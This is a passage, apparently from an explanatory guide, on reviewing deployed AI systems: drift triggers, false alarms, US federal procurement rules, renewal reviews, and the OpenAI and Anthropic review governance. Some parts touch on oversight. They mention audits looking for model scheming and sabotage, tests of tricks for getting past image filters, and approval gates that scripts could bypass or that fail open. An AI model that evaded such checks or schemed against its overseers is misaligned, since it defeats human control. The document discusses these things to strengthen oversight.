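| 10 | 85.0% | 0.5 | 1.0 (review due) | 5.0 |

If the hospital compares each version only with the one before, it will never hold a review, even though by the tenth update the software will miss 50 more of every 1,000 patients with sepsis than the original did. The hospital should therefore compare each version with the last one that reviewers examined, which makes a review due after every second update.

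But if the reviewers accept a one-point loss each time, the hospital will hold five reviews and still end up at 85%. It also needs a fixed minimum, such as 88%, which the fifth update would fail.

The EU code partly guards against this kind of drift by requiring any new reference model to have passed a full assessment. Anthropic's rule for analysing individual models offers less protection because its baseline moves.

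The hospital also needs enough cases to detect the losses. With 500 sepsis cases, the standard error of a 90% score is about 1.3 points, so a half-point loss would be too small to detect, and a trigger set at a one-point loss would go off largely by chance. Running both versions on the same cases would help, as it did with the support tickets.

### False alarms

A trigger that responds to chance causes the opposite problem. Suppose a doctor rereads 50 of the software's ratings every week, and the hospital sets its limit so that a healthy system crosses it only 5% of the time. That sounds strict, but the hospital runs the check 52 times a year. If the weeks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is:

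1 − 0.95^52 ≈ 0.93

The hospital will have an average of 2.6 false alarms a year. If it tracks ten independent measures in this way, it will have at least one false alarm in about 40% of weeks. Staff who hold a full review each time and find nothing will soon stop taking the alarms seriously.

The hospital could wait for two alarms in a row, which would cut the chance of a false trigger in a year to about 11%, but it would notice real faults later. If a real decline sets off the alarm in half of all weeks, the hospital would wait two weeks on average for one alarm and six weeks for two in a row.

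A better response to an alarm is to check a larger sample from the same week. The doctor could reread another 300 ratings, and the hospital would hold a review only if those looked bad too. If the larger sample wrongly looks bad 1% of the time, the hospital will hold an unnecessary review about once in 38 years. Similarly, the EU code's lighter evaluations can lead to more thorough ones.

Some alarms, such as a model reaching the internet during an offline test, should skip the second check.

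### Repeating only the affected work

Under Busany's April 2026 scheme, what a team must re-evaluate depends on which part of the system changed. The examples here apply the scheme to the customer-support assistant.

| What changed | Example | What the team does |
|---|---|---|
| The range of options grows | The team allows a new style of prompt | Keeps the incumbent and considers new candidates |
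| The incumbent is no longer allowed | The supplier withdraws its model | Switches to a fallback that meets the rules |
| The test set | Newer tickets replace old ones | Tests the incumbent again before comparing candidates with it |
| The release criteria | The limit on biased answers falls from 5% to 3% | Judges the existing results by the new limit before looking for new candidates |

A scheduled review date can also trigger re-evaluation, as can a drift in performance when nobody has edited anything.

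The scheme can save a lot of work when the release criteria change. Suppose earlier tests put the current system's rate of biased answers between 1% and 4%, and the system met the old limit but does not clearly meet the new one. The team can learn this from its files in a few minutes.

The scheme works best when the parts do not affect one another. With language models they often do. For example, a new search tool may change how a model follows an old prompt. The team should also run a small test on abilities that the change was not supposed to affect. Busany's example of this is invented, so it does not show how often a team would miss such an effect.

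The Council on Criminal Justice's *Appendix H* takes a blunter approach. It recommends reassessing substantial-risk systems every year, and it calls for a full new assessment of a system after any of these events:

- An update changes its core functions, how it learns or how it reaches decisions.
- An agency applies it to new uses or new groups of people.
- It behaves unexpectedly, makes systematic errors or performs worse.
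- Someone identifies bias, unequal effects or a constitutional problem.
- Relevant laws, policies or human rights conditions change.

An AI feature added to an ordinary product counts as a new AI system. This rule is useful because a routine update to a police records program might add a button that summarises witness statements, without anyone deciding to buy AI.

A full assessment is easier to order than a partial one, and a small police department may have nobody who can tell which tests a change affects. But laws and policies change often, and a department that took the last item literally would be reassessing almost constantly. Large agencies would do better with something like Busany's scheme, as long as they start with a full assessment and keep its results.

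The appendix also says vendors should conduct the new assessment. That fits badly with the council's main framework, which warns agencies not to rely on vendors' claims alone. A vendor has an interest in finding that its update changed nothing important. The agency should lead the assessment and require the vendor to supply the data.

### When a new risk class appears

A reassessment can move a system into a different risk class. Under the Council on Criminal Justice's framework, an agency first checks whether a use is prohibited, then rates its risk as low or substantial and records the result in a memo. The council's *Appendix E* (2026) provides a template for the memo. If a system moves to a higher class, the agency should immediately start meeting all of that class's requirements. If it becomes prohibited, the agency should stop using it immediately.

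The rule for prohibited systems is clear, but the rule for substantial-risk systems sets no deadline for finishing a review. An agency could begin at once and take a year to finish, while a jail kept using a substantial-risk tool that had passed only the checks for a low-risk one. Reviewers should set a deadline and decide what limits apply until then.

An AI system needs another review when a law or policy adds a category of harm that nobody tested for. The July 2026 regulation added a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. It also applies to systems already on the market, because the exemption for older high-risk systems does not cover prohibited practices.

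A provider of a general image generator breaks the ban if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. An earlier review of picture quality and copyright would provide almost no evidence on either point. The provider has to write test requests, including ones that use likely tricks for getting past its filters, and run them on every version it still offers. It also has to test carefully, since producing child abuse material is normally a crime. The regulation allows for legitimate safety testing where national law provides a defence.

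A company with 40 systems cannot test them all on the same day. It should list those that could cause the new harm, then test them, starting with the ones that the most people can reach. If a test will take weeks to build, reviewers can restrict the riskiest features in the meantime.

Good tests do not yet exist for some risks. The EU code requires companies to consider harmful manipulation, such as the use of a model to mislead voters on a large scale. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory and has not set levels for it, though it has for cyberattacks. The company believes that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. This is plausible because an influence campaign involves many accounts and a real audience, which are hard to reproduce in a test. But without good tests, candidate reviewers have no result that could stop a release. They should record the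 risk as unknown rather than low, and schedule an early operating review of what monitoring has found.

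## Reviews by buyers and at contract renewal

An organisation that buys an AI system usually has to review it without seeing the training data, the design documents or the developer's full test results. The vendor may treat these as trade secrets, or may have bought the model from another company and never seen them either. But the buyer can refuse to pay, and it knows its own setting. A hospital, for example, knows how many of its patients need an interpreter and how few nurses work at night.

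A buyer's bargaining power changes over the life of a contract. Before the first purchase, vendors compete for the buyer's money, but the buyer has seen little more than demonstrations. Halfway through the contract, the buyer has plenty of evidence from using the system but is already committed to paying for it. At renewal, the buyer has that evidence and is free to leave, so renewal is a good trigger for a review even if nothing has gone wrong.

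The threat to leave works only if the buyer can afford to switch. Suppose the hospital pays $200,000 a year for its triage software and a rival offers an equally good product for $180,000. Over a three-year renewal, the lower price would save $60,000, but converting records, retraining nurses and testing the new software would cost $150,000. The current vendor could raise its price to almost $230,000 a year and still cost the hospital less than switching. If the contract required the vendor to hand over the data in a usable format, and this reduced the switching cost to $45,000, the vendor would have to charge less than $195,000 a year to keep the business.

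### The US federal rules

Two April 2025 memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how federal agencies are run, set the main rules for civilian US agencies. M-25-21 covers the use of AI, and M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), covers buying it.

M-25-21 applies its strictest rules to *high-impact* AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. If the triage hospital belonged to a federal agency, its software would probably qualify, because the memorandum presumes that assessing patients' risk is high-impact. An official who disagrees has to explain why in writing. A use can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so it isn't enough to point out that a nurse makes the final decision.

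Before deploying a high-impact system, the agency must test it and complete an impact assessment. The assessment covers the system's purpose, data, costs and effects on people, and includes a schedule for reassessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and a named official signs to accept the risk. After deployment, the agency must watch for changes in the system, its data and its setting. It must also have procedures for reassessing the system after a *significant modification*, a change that makes earlier evaluations, training or documentation misleading.

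If a high-impact use does not comply, the agency must safely stop using the AI. Small, short pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. That officer can also waive a requirement if meeting it would increase the overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The second ground is worrying, because the more an agency depends on a tool, the easier it is to argue that the agency cannot manage without it. The officer must recertify each waiver every year, and the agency must normally publish a summary.

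Renewal is a trigger under M-25-22. The memorandum applies to new contracts, and to older ones when an agency exercises an option (a contractual right to renew or extend) after 30 September 2025. A contract signed in 2023 therefore comes under the memorandum the next time the agency extends it. But an option normally extends a contract on its existing terms, so the agency has to negotiate any clauses that the memorandum requires and the contract lacks before exercising the option.

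Those clauses must let the agency evaluate the system regularly, for example every quarter. The agency should test on its own data, which should resemble the real cases and be inaccessible to the vendor. Keeping the data from the vendor is hard to reconcile with M-25-21, which lets an agency without access to a model send its evaluation data to the vendor and collect the results. The agency could send one batch of cases without the correct answers, never use that batch again, and keep the rest for later tests.

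M-25-22 is weaker on updates. It encourages agencies to require that a new version meet performance standards before deployment, or that the vendor restore the old version if the new one fails. Agencies need only consider asking for notice of new AI features. The memorandum also excludes national security systems and common commercial products that include some AI, such as a word processor that corrects grammar.

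### Changes in 2026

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the government, has since written a standard contract clause for large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. It took effect on 19 October 2026. Contracting officers can decide whether to add it to existing contracts, as Will (2026) explains in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The clause gives the government the right to run automated tests on a model and to suspend its use at any time. The vendor has seven days to report a change that materially increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes the output less accurate.

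The clause overrides conflicting terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. This matters because a vendor's standard terms may let it change its product at any time.

The government can test for "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses. In *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that officials could use this wording to reject vendors whose content they dislike. A buyer should be free to test for bias, but a vendor cannot prepare for a test with undefined criteria, and an agency could choose the criteria after seeing the system's answers. The Pentagon issued its own guidance in October to carry out the president's directives on "truth-seeking" and "ideological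 neutrality" (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

M-25-21 presumes that AI used to screen job applicants is high-impact. In August 2026 the federal personnel office said that AI which supports the evaluation of applicants probably falls outside that category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). The two positions can be consistent if the AI's output is not a principal basis for the decision. But if a recruiter with 900 applications reads only the 50 that the software summarised most favourably, the software has in effect rejected 850 people. A renewal review should therefore check how staff use the output, whatever category the agency chose when it bought the tool.

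### Systems that nobody reviewed at the start

Many systems were in use before their owners had any review process. The Council on Criminal Justice's *Guidance for Deployed AI Systems* helps agencies decide which of these systems to assess first.

| Priority | Systems |
|---|---|
| 1. Assess immediately | Those that influence detention, sentencing or release, monitor individuals, or have led to complaints, errors or legal challenges |
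| 2. Assess soon | Those near contract renewal, significantly updated since deployment, holding sensitive personal data, or suspected of working worse for some groups |
| 3. Assess on the regular schedule | Administrative systems with little effect on individuals, existing documentation and no known concerns |

A harmless scheduling tool thus moves up the list when its contract is about to end, which is sensible because the agency will soon lose its chance to improve the terms. However, the guidance doesn't specify how long before renewal a review should start, and an agency with a dozen systems in the first group could still be working through them when a contract in the second group renews. The agency should put renewal dates in a calendar and assess those systems before renewal, wherever they stand in the queue.

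The agency then assesses the system as if for the first time, asking, "If this system were proposed today, would you approve it?" This removes the advantage a system gets from already being in use. A system that passes can continue, with extra safeguards and contract amendments if needed. If the agency would now class it as "Generally Avoid", it should look for alternatives and not renew without a review by its leaders. The agency must stop using a prohibited system. It records the decision, who approved it, any conditions and the date of the next assessment.

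In *Ongoing Monitoring and Assessment*, the council advises agencies to negotiate monitoring and assessment duties into their contracts. At a minimum, it says, agencies should discuss with vendors what will trigger a reassessment and how the agencies will get the data. That minimum is too low, because a vendor can later refuse to do what it agreed to in a meeting.

### A renewal review, step by step

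Suppose the vendor promised in its contract with the hospital that the triage software would catch at least 90% of sepsis cases. The reviewers first compare that figure with the hospital's own results, since the vendor's average across all customers may hide a problem at this hospital. The software caught 172 of the hospital's last 200 sepsis cases, or 86%. If its true rate were still 90%, it would catch 172 or fewer only about 4% of the time, so the reviewers have reason to ask the vendor for an explanation.

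Next, the reviewers list every change to the model, the prompt and the features, with its date and any notice the vendor gave. They find that the vendor updated the model halfway through those 200 cases. The software caught 91 of the 100 cases before the update and 81 of the 100 after it. Chance could account for some of the difference, but the update is the obvious thing to investigate first.

They then read the complaints and incident reports, including those the vendor closed as solved. Three complaints about frozen readings may share one cause that nobody has fixed, even if each led to its own repair.

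The reviewers also ask whether the hospital still needs the software. The hospital may have hired enough nurses to assess every patient within five minutes, or its records system may now include a similar tool at no extra cost. M-25-22 advises agencies to set criteria for retiring a system and names changes in cost, needs and performance as reasons to reconsider the system.

| Decision | When it makes sense | What the hospital does next |
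|---|---|---|
| Renew | The software keeps its promises and the hospital still needs it | Sets the date of the next review |
| Renegotiate | It is useful, but its performance or the contract falls short | Gets the missing terms in writing before signing |
| Rebid | The need remains, but another vendor might do better | Invites offers, with a short extension if necessary |
| End | The need has gone or the risk is too high | Plans the switch-off and recovers its data |

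In this example, renegotiation makes the most sense. The hospital could offer a six-month extension on condition that the vendor restores the earlier model or gets the new one back to 90%.

Ending a contract takes planning. The Australian Government's technical standard requires agencies to analyse the effects of retiring a system, announce the retirement in advance and keep the compliance records. If a hospital switched off its triage software without warning, nurses who relied on it would immediately have to rate every patient's urgency without it.

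### Contract terms that make a review possible

The hospital cannot carry out these steps if the vendor holds all the records. It needs four rights, which it should agree on with the vendor before signing the first contract.

| Term | What the buyer needs | What the federal texts provide |
|---|---|---|
| Data access | Logs and outputs, plus time to test on its own cases | M-25-22: vendors must give agencies the access and time for independent tests |
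| Notice of changes | A warning before the model changes, and a period with both versions available | GSA clause: reasonable efforts to offer access to the new model for 30 days (major versions) or 15 days (minor ones) while the old one still runs |
| Audit rights | Permission to test the live system and to see how the vendor tests it | M-25-22: the contract must describe the vendor's testing; GSA clause: the government can test the system as its staff use it |
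| Exit help | Usable data, help with the transfer and proof of deletion | M-25-22: protection against dependence on one vendor; GSA clause: a written record that the vendor has deleted government data, including copies and customised model weights |

Zava (2026) details the GSA clause on new models, live testing and deletion in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, and recommends copying the clause's structure in private contracts. Zava adds that a trial period is useless to a buyer without its own tests. The buyer should run both models on a prepared set of cases and compare failures, delays and the cost of each completed task.

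The clause also gives vendors some protection. According to Will, it caps a vendor's liability for shutdown costs at 25% of the affected order if the government ends the contract because the vendor broke it. On a $1 million order, an agency that spent $400,000 on the shutdown would have to pay at least $150,000 itself. A small agency might keep a poor system to avoid that bill.

### A model replaced without notice

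Suppose the triage vendor switches to a cheaper model 14 months into a three-year contract without telling anyone. The hospital can detect this by running the same 500 past visits through the software every week and comparing the ratings with the previous week's. It doesn't need to know the correct ratings. If about ten ratings normally change because of randomness in the model, and 45 change this week, something is different. To find out whether the new version is worse, the hospital needs a separate set of visits that the vendor hasn't seen, because the vendor will have seen the original 500.

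The replacement model is a new candidate that nurses are already relying on, although the vendor may be right that it is better and that the hospital bought a service rather than a particular model. Reviewers should first decide whether to go back to the old model, turn the software off or keep it with tighter limits while they test. They also need the exact date the model changed, to check patients who have received low ratings since then. The hospital then holds the candidate review that should have come before the change, and an incident review if the change harmed anyone or nearly did.

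Even if the new model passes, the vendor should be held accountable for not disclosing the change, because its next secret change may be worse. The hospital's legal position depends on the contract. Under the GSA clause, the seven days for reporting a harmful change start only when the vendor identifies it, so a vendor that never looked for harm could say it had nothing to report. The duty to offer access to the new model beforehand would help, but it requires only "reasonable efforts". GSA's June 2026 draft proposed 30 days' written notice before a vendor changed model providers, according to the law firm Parker Poe (2026). A private buyer could ask for the same notice and the right to end the contract without penalty if the new model fails its tests.

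Sometimes the vendor does not control the change either. Zava's example is Anthropic's announcement on 30 September 2026 that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November. The GSA clause gives a vendor five business days to pass on the news when another company decides to retire a model. A vendor that used all five would have told its customers on 7 October, leaving them 54 days. That is enough for a buyer whose tests are ready, but probably not for one that must write tests and then find another vendor.

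### Late and automatic renewals

A renewal review cannot replace operating and incident reviews, because a faulty system can harm people for three years before its contract ends. Agencies also don't have to wait for renewal to act, since the duty in M-25-21 to stop non-compliant use applies whatever the contract's end date. In early 2026, the government ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. According to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, this followed a dispute over the Defense Department's demand to use the company's model for "all lawful purposes". The order shows that a government can drop a supplier quickly, but it doesn't show that agencies act on poor performance, because the dispute was about terms of use.

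Many contracts also renew automatically unless the buyer objects in time. Suppose the hospital's contract ends on 31 December and renews unless the hospital gives 90 days' notice. The last day to object is 2 October. But if buying a replacement takes six months and testing it takes two, the hospital has to start by the end of April to have one ready on 31 December. Its renewal review should therefore fall in March or April. Better still, the contract could end unless someone signs an extension, as with federal options, which an official already has to exercise.

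Neither the OMB memoranda nor the council's guidance reports how often agencies reassess or end AI contracts. M-25-21 creates a partial record by requiring most agencies to publish a list of their AI uses at least once a year. Researchers could compare one year's list with the next and count the uses that disappeared. To learn why, they would need the agencies' decision records, because a vendor may have withdrawn the product or an official may have merged two entries.

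## What a review can decide and who is bound by it

At a contract renewal, a buyer decides whether to renew, renegotiate, rebid or leave. Reviews of the system itself have eight usual outcomes, listed here roughly from mildest to most severe.

| Outcome | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | The version may go ahead as proposed | The hospital accepts version 1.1 after testing it |
| Approve with conditions | It may go ahead if certain people do certain things | A nurse confirms every low rating |
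| Restrict | Only some people or purposes may use it | Adult patients only, on the day shift |
| Send back | The developer has to change it and return | Version 1.0 misses too many older patients with sepsis |
| Hold | Nobody proceeds until missing evidence arrives | OpenAI's largest training run waits for results from smaller ones |
| Roll back | Users return to the previous version | OpenAI withdraws the flattering ChatGPT update |
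| Suspend | Everyone stops using the system for now | The hospital switches the software off until it can detect stale data |
| Retire | Use ends for good | The hospital replaces the software |

The order is approximate, since a rollback may interrupt users for an hour while a hold delays a developer by months. A rollback works only if the older version lacks the fault. The frozen blood pressure feed would have given any version of the triage software outdated readings, so the hospital had to suspend the software.

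Where either a condition or a restriction would work, the restriction is usually more reliable. A condition depends on someone continuing to do a task. If the nurse who confirms low ratings goes home ill, the software keeps producing them without confirmation. The software can enforce some restrictions by itself, for example by refusing to open a child's record.

Two further outcomes affect more than one version of a system. Reviewers can *reclassify* a system, which changes the duties that apply to it. Suppose the hospital found that nurses confirmed nearly every rating within two seconds. The software would in effect be deciding who waits, and the hospital could move it to a class with stricter tests. Reviewers can also ask for a change of policy, such as a rule that every screen showing vital signs must include the time staff measured them. That rule would apply to a dozen other systems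 these reviewers never examined, so the people responsible for those systems should have a say in it.

A policy change can also weaken protection. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to lower its safeguards in an area if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, and it must announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The reasoning is that a safeguard achieves little if criminals can get the same help elsewhere. However, the clause lets the least careful company lower the minimum standard for the others.

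### What the record should contain

People who were not at the meeting have to be able to act on the record. The record for version 1.2 of the triage software might look like this.

| Entry | What the hospital writes |
|---|---|
| Version | 1.2, with a *hash*, a short code computed from the files that changes if anyone edits them |
| Permitted use | Adults who do not need an interpreter, day shift only |
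| Evidence | Results on the locked test set, and a replay of the frozen feed |
| Known gaps | Few test patients over 90 |
| Decision and reasons | Approved with conditions, because it catches more sepsis than nurses alone and now blocks ratings based on stale data |
| Dissent | One doctor wanted another month of silent use |
| Residual risk | The software and the nurse may miss the same heart attack; the medical director accepts this |
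| Conditions | A nurse confirms every low rating; the head nurse checks a sample each Friday |
| Approval lapses | After six months, after any change to the model or prompt, or if monitoring stops for a day |

The last entry does more than trigger a review, because the hospital stops using the software by default if approval lapses. After a trigger alone, the system normally stays in use until the review takes place, so a hospital too busy to hold the review keeps using it. Stopping can also be dangerous, because nurses may be out of practice at rating every patient themselves. The record should therefore include who will be warned before the approval expires and how the department will work without the software.

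Reviewers can make the lapse conditions more precise by asking what would have changed their decision. *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) describes a program that does this automatically when an AI agent requests an action. It stores each decision with the reasons, the evidence and the version of the rules in force at the time, then identifies which changes would have altered the result. In the paper's example, the program allows an action. It would have referred the action to a person if a key piece of evidence had been missing, and refused it if it would have sent secret data outside the company. The hospital's reviewers could do the same by hand. If they would have refused version 1.2 without a nurse to confirm low ratings, approval should lapse on any shift without one.

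### Who advises and who decides

Some reviewers can only recommend an outcome, and the person who receives the recommendation may ignore it. OpenAI and Anthropic both leave the final decision to executives but place different checks on them.

| | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the risk | The Safety Advisory Group, whose members and chair the leadership appoints | Staff experts, with comments from other staff and usually from outsiders |
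| Who decides | The chief executive or someone the chief executive designates | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| What the board does | A board committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them | It hears of decisions afterwards, but must approve in one case |
| What staff can see | A summary of results and recommendations on request, with limits for sensitive material | The full Risk Report for at least 200 employees, and a lightly redacted one for everyone with regular clearance |

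When a model needs safeguards, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can recommend deployment, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find the safeguards insufficient and suggest stronger ones or a narrower deployment. The group tries to keep its demands as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible". If OpenAI's leadership goes ahead with deployment, it also accepts any residual risk.

The leadership can also decide without the group, which can't "filibuster", or block a decision by delaying it. That makes sense in an emergency, when waiting for a committee could prolong a danger. But the same rule would let leaders release a system without the group's advice. OpenAI could fix this by letting leaders stop a system on their own but requiring them to hear the group before releasing one. The framework also doesn't expressly require OpenAI to tell the public when leaders have rejected the group's advice.

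OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines for training runs are stricter because they give each of three senior people a veto. The head of safety could therefore block a training run, while the advisory group can only advise against releasing the finished model. OpenAI's planned revision of the framework would be a good time to resolve this difference.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the final decision on a Risk Report to two people but does not explain what happens if they disagree. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that chooses some of the company's directors, normally receive the report after the two have approved it. The board and the Trust must also approve it if a major reason for going ahead is *marginal risk analysis*, the argument that a company's own systems add relatively little risk, given the danger that other companies' systems pose anyway.

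Suppose Anthropic found that its model could help a terrorist, but judged that a rival's model already gave the same help. That argument for going ahead could be correct, but every company in the industry could use it, so it is wise to ask people further from the business to approve it. The word "major" is the weak point, because the same policy has the Responsible Scaling Officer make judgement calls about what the policy means. One of the two people whose decision would go to the board may therefore also decide whether it has to go there.

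The companies also differ in who can change the rules. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. At OpenAI, the advisory group recommends changes, and the same leaders who release models decide whether to make those changes, subject to reversal by the board.

### Outside review of Risk Reports

METR's review of part of Anthropic's first Risk Report went beyond what the policy now requires. The policy requires outside review only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version is significantly redacted. The trust can request a review in other cases.

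A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also counts if AI progress doubles in speed and automated research is a plausible cause. By double, Anthropic means two years of progress in one. If computing power and the efficiency of training each tripled in a normal year, their combined effect would be a ninefold gain, and a year at double speed would bring:

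9 × 9 = 81

That bar is so high that a model could help people make biological weapons and still fall well short of it. Anthropic could then redact most of the report without having to show an outsider the full version. The redaction test is better designed. A report is significantly redacted if a reader of the public version could not meaningfully judge whether the company's conclusions are right. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the trust can each make that finding.

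Anthropic chooses the reviewers, with the trust's approval. They need experience with tests for dangerous abilities, and neither they nor their organisation may have a financial interest in Anthropic. Reviewers and their superiors may not be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone who works at Anthropic. The policy also gives an example of a team it rules out, one whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies.

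Reviewers receive the report, with almost nothing removed, within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. They can publish anything except confidential information, such as a model's size or design, and may criticize how Anthropic behaved during the review. They also assess the redactions, and can tell the public that a missing passage matters to their disagreement with the company without disclosing what it contains. This is the most useful part of the arrangement, because readers of a redacted report could not learn this otherwise.

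Two features weaken the review. Anthropic can divide the report among several reviewers, as long as at least one sees each section, so an expert on biology might never learn that the security section describes a way to steal the model. The review can also arrive more than a month after the executives have decided, and it has no power to stop anything. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the trust consider the report, which would help with the timing.

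### Reviewers from inside and outside

People who favour inside reviewers usually argue that insiders can see more, understand the systems better and work faster. Those who favour outside reviewers argue that employees have reasons to be lenient with their employer, and that the public will not believe them even when they are strict.

Insiders currently have better access. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, distinguish documents that describe how a company is supposed to work from interviews, incident records and logs, which show how it does work. An auditor who sees only the documents can confirm that a control exists on paper but not that anyone uses it. Boeing had written procedures for the 737 MAX, but auditors found that staff systematically failed to follow them.

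A company decides how much outside reviewers can see. OpenAI gave Apollo Research limited, temporary access to the private reasoning of two models so it could look for scheming. When METR reviewed a 2025 Anthropic report on sabotage, it mostly had to rely on the company's answers to detailed questions rather than on the sensitive evidence. Secure rooms and monitored sessions can give reviewers more access. Under the assurance framework by Kim and colleagues, a company that withholds its records would get the lowest of four grades, "inadequate access to perform the evaluation", instead of a vague report.

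AI developers employ many of the people who understand their models best, but those people may never have conducted an audit. Accounting firms know how to collect evidence and report to a board, but they may know little about language models. If a company moves engineers from its safety team into audit, they might have to judge controls they recently designed. The usual remedy is a waiting period before they review their old team's work.

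Outside reviewers are more independent than inside ones, but the advantage is smaller than it first appears, because a firm that audits a company may also want to sell it consulting, and the company can hire a different auditor next year. Inside reviewers can gain some independence by reporting to the board instead of to the managers they check, as internal auditors in banks do. Neither using outsiders nor having insiders report to the board gives reviewers the standing to get changes made.

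Insiders have a clear speed advantage in reviewing individual releases. Gomez and colleagues describe a rapid audit that takes six to eight weeks, and cite an estimate that major models came out about every 110 days. The audit would take up 38% to 51% of that interval. A company that releases a model every two months would have almost no time left before the next release. Frequent audits also tire the people who answer the questions, and can take safety staff away from their own work.

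The same paper rates three ways to staff an audit department. Under *co-sourcing*, a company keeps its own head of audit, who brings in outside specialists.

| Kind of risk | In-house | Co-sourced | Outsourced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little independence | Medium | Low | Low |
| Too little expertise | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Leaks of sensitive data | Low | Medium | High |
| Cost and inflexibility | Medium | Low | Medium |

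The table's ratings clearly favour co-sourcing, but they are the researchers' judgements rather than measurements. The table also has no row for the main drawback the paper finds in co-sourcing, the work of coordinating two groups and settling who is responsible for what.

The choice between inside and outside reviewers can change over time. The British bank Monzo began with outsourced auditors in 2018 and had brought most of the work in-house by 2024. The two groups can also split the work. Rules about who decides change slowly, so a yearly outside audit of them can stay useful for months, while findings about a model go out of date quickly. It would be reasonable for insiders to review every release and for outsiders to check regularly whether those reviews work. The outsiders should examine real releases as well as written procedures. The credit-reporting company Equifax had documented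 its risks before its 2017 data breach but still failed to patch known flaws that attackers then used.

There is little evidence that outside review improves AI systems. Kim and colleagues tried their framework on two systems, one that tagged business documents at a large private firm and one that helped a public agency allocate housing assistance. They interviewed four people about the first and seven about the second. They found problems, including that one system's intended users had not asked for it and responded badly to it in testing. However, the document tagger was already out of service, and it is easier to find faults in a project known to have failed. The researchers did not collect the data or performance records needed to check the systems' results, so they mainly tested the interview part of their framework.

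They also asked six experts for their opinions, which were mostly positive, but the experts had seen a ten-minute presentation and had not used the framework. One expert could not imagine any organisation they had worked with "subjecting themselves to third-party assurance". The study did not follow a system over time or compare teams with and without the framework. One of its funders was a research centre sponsored by PwC, which sells assurance services. The results suggest that the framework is worth a larger trial, but do not yet show that it makes systems safer.

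### The White House accord

A government can press companies to invite outside reviewers when they otherwise have little reason to do so. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed a safety accord. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) lists its four layers: safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by company boards. Both this article and Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describe the accord as voluntary, though the signatories called it "morally binding". Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) summarises part of the bargain as "police yourselves". The accord leaves room for federal legislation later.

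The accord set no dates, but in early December the companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed on some with the administration's AI task force, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance.

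These dates are close enough to test the companies' good faith, and outsiders can easily check whether a company has published a roadmap. The companies have agreed to hire auditors, but Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. An auditor who starts on 31 December will have had one month to work by the day the board committee is due to meet. The standards may come into force that same day. The committee could therefore have little evidence except the company's own account.

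A company that missed every deadline would face embarrassment, and perhaps a greater chance of legislation. That pressure may be enough to make companies hire auditors, since a failure to hire one is easy to report. The pressure is weaker once an audit finds a fault, because the public may never see the finding and a voluntary accord cannot force a company to act on it. It would help if each company next committed to publishing the date of its first audit, the number of serious findings and how many remain unresolved.

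### A refusal that stops nothing

A decision may have no effect even when the person making it has full authority. Suppose the hospital's reviewers refuse to allow the triage software on the night shift and record this in the minutes. If night nurses use the same computers and logins as the day staff, they can still open the software until someone changes the access settings.

Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, applies four conditions from earlier research to check whether a human approval step works.

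| Condition | How the hospital could fail it |
|---|---|
| The reviewer can stop or change the action | An engineer can install a rejected version from another server |
| The reviewer can see the relevant evidence in time | The report gives overall accuracy but no results for older patients |
| The reviewer is free to use their judgement | A request counts as approved if nobody answers within 48 hours |
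| The reviewer intends to check the right risk and is prepared to | The reviewer thinks the job is to check the layout of the screen |

Jarmak's own approval queue failed this kind of audit. It was supposed to reserve certain decisions for people, but scripts could bypass it when components were missing. The link between the command a person had reviewed and the command the computer ran was also weak. Another of Jarmak's systems was meant to block code changes until someone had reproduced the fault, but it stopped blocking them when one required program was missing, which engineers call *failing open*.

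To prevent these failures, the hospital could make its installation program check the approval record. The program would install a version only if its hash matched an unexpired approval, and only for the permitted users. If it could not reach the record, it would install nothing. The hospital should then try to make these checks fail on a test copy by submitting a rejected version, one whose approval has expired and a file edited after the review, and by taking the record offline.

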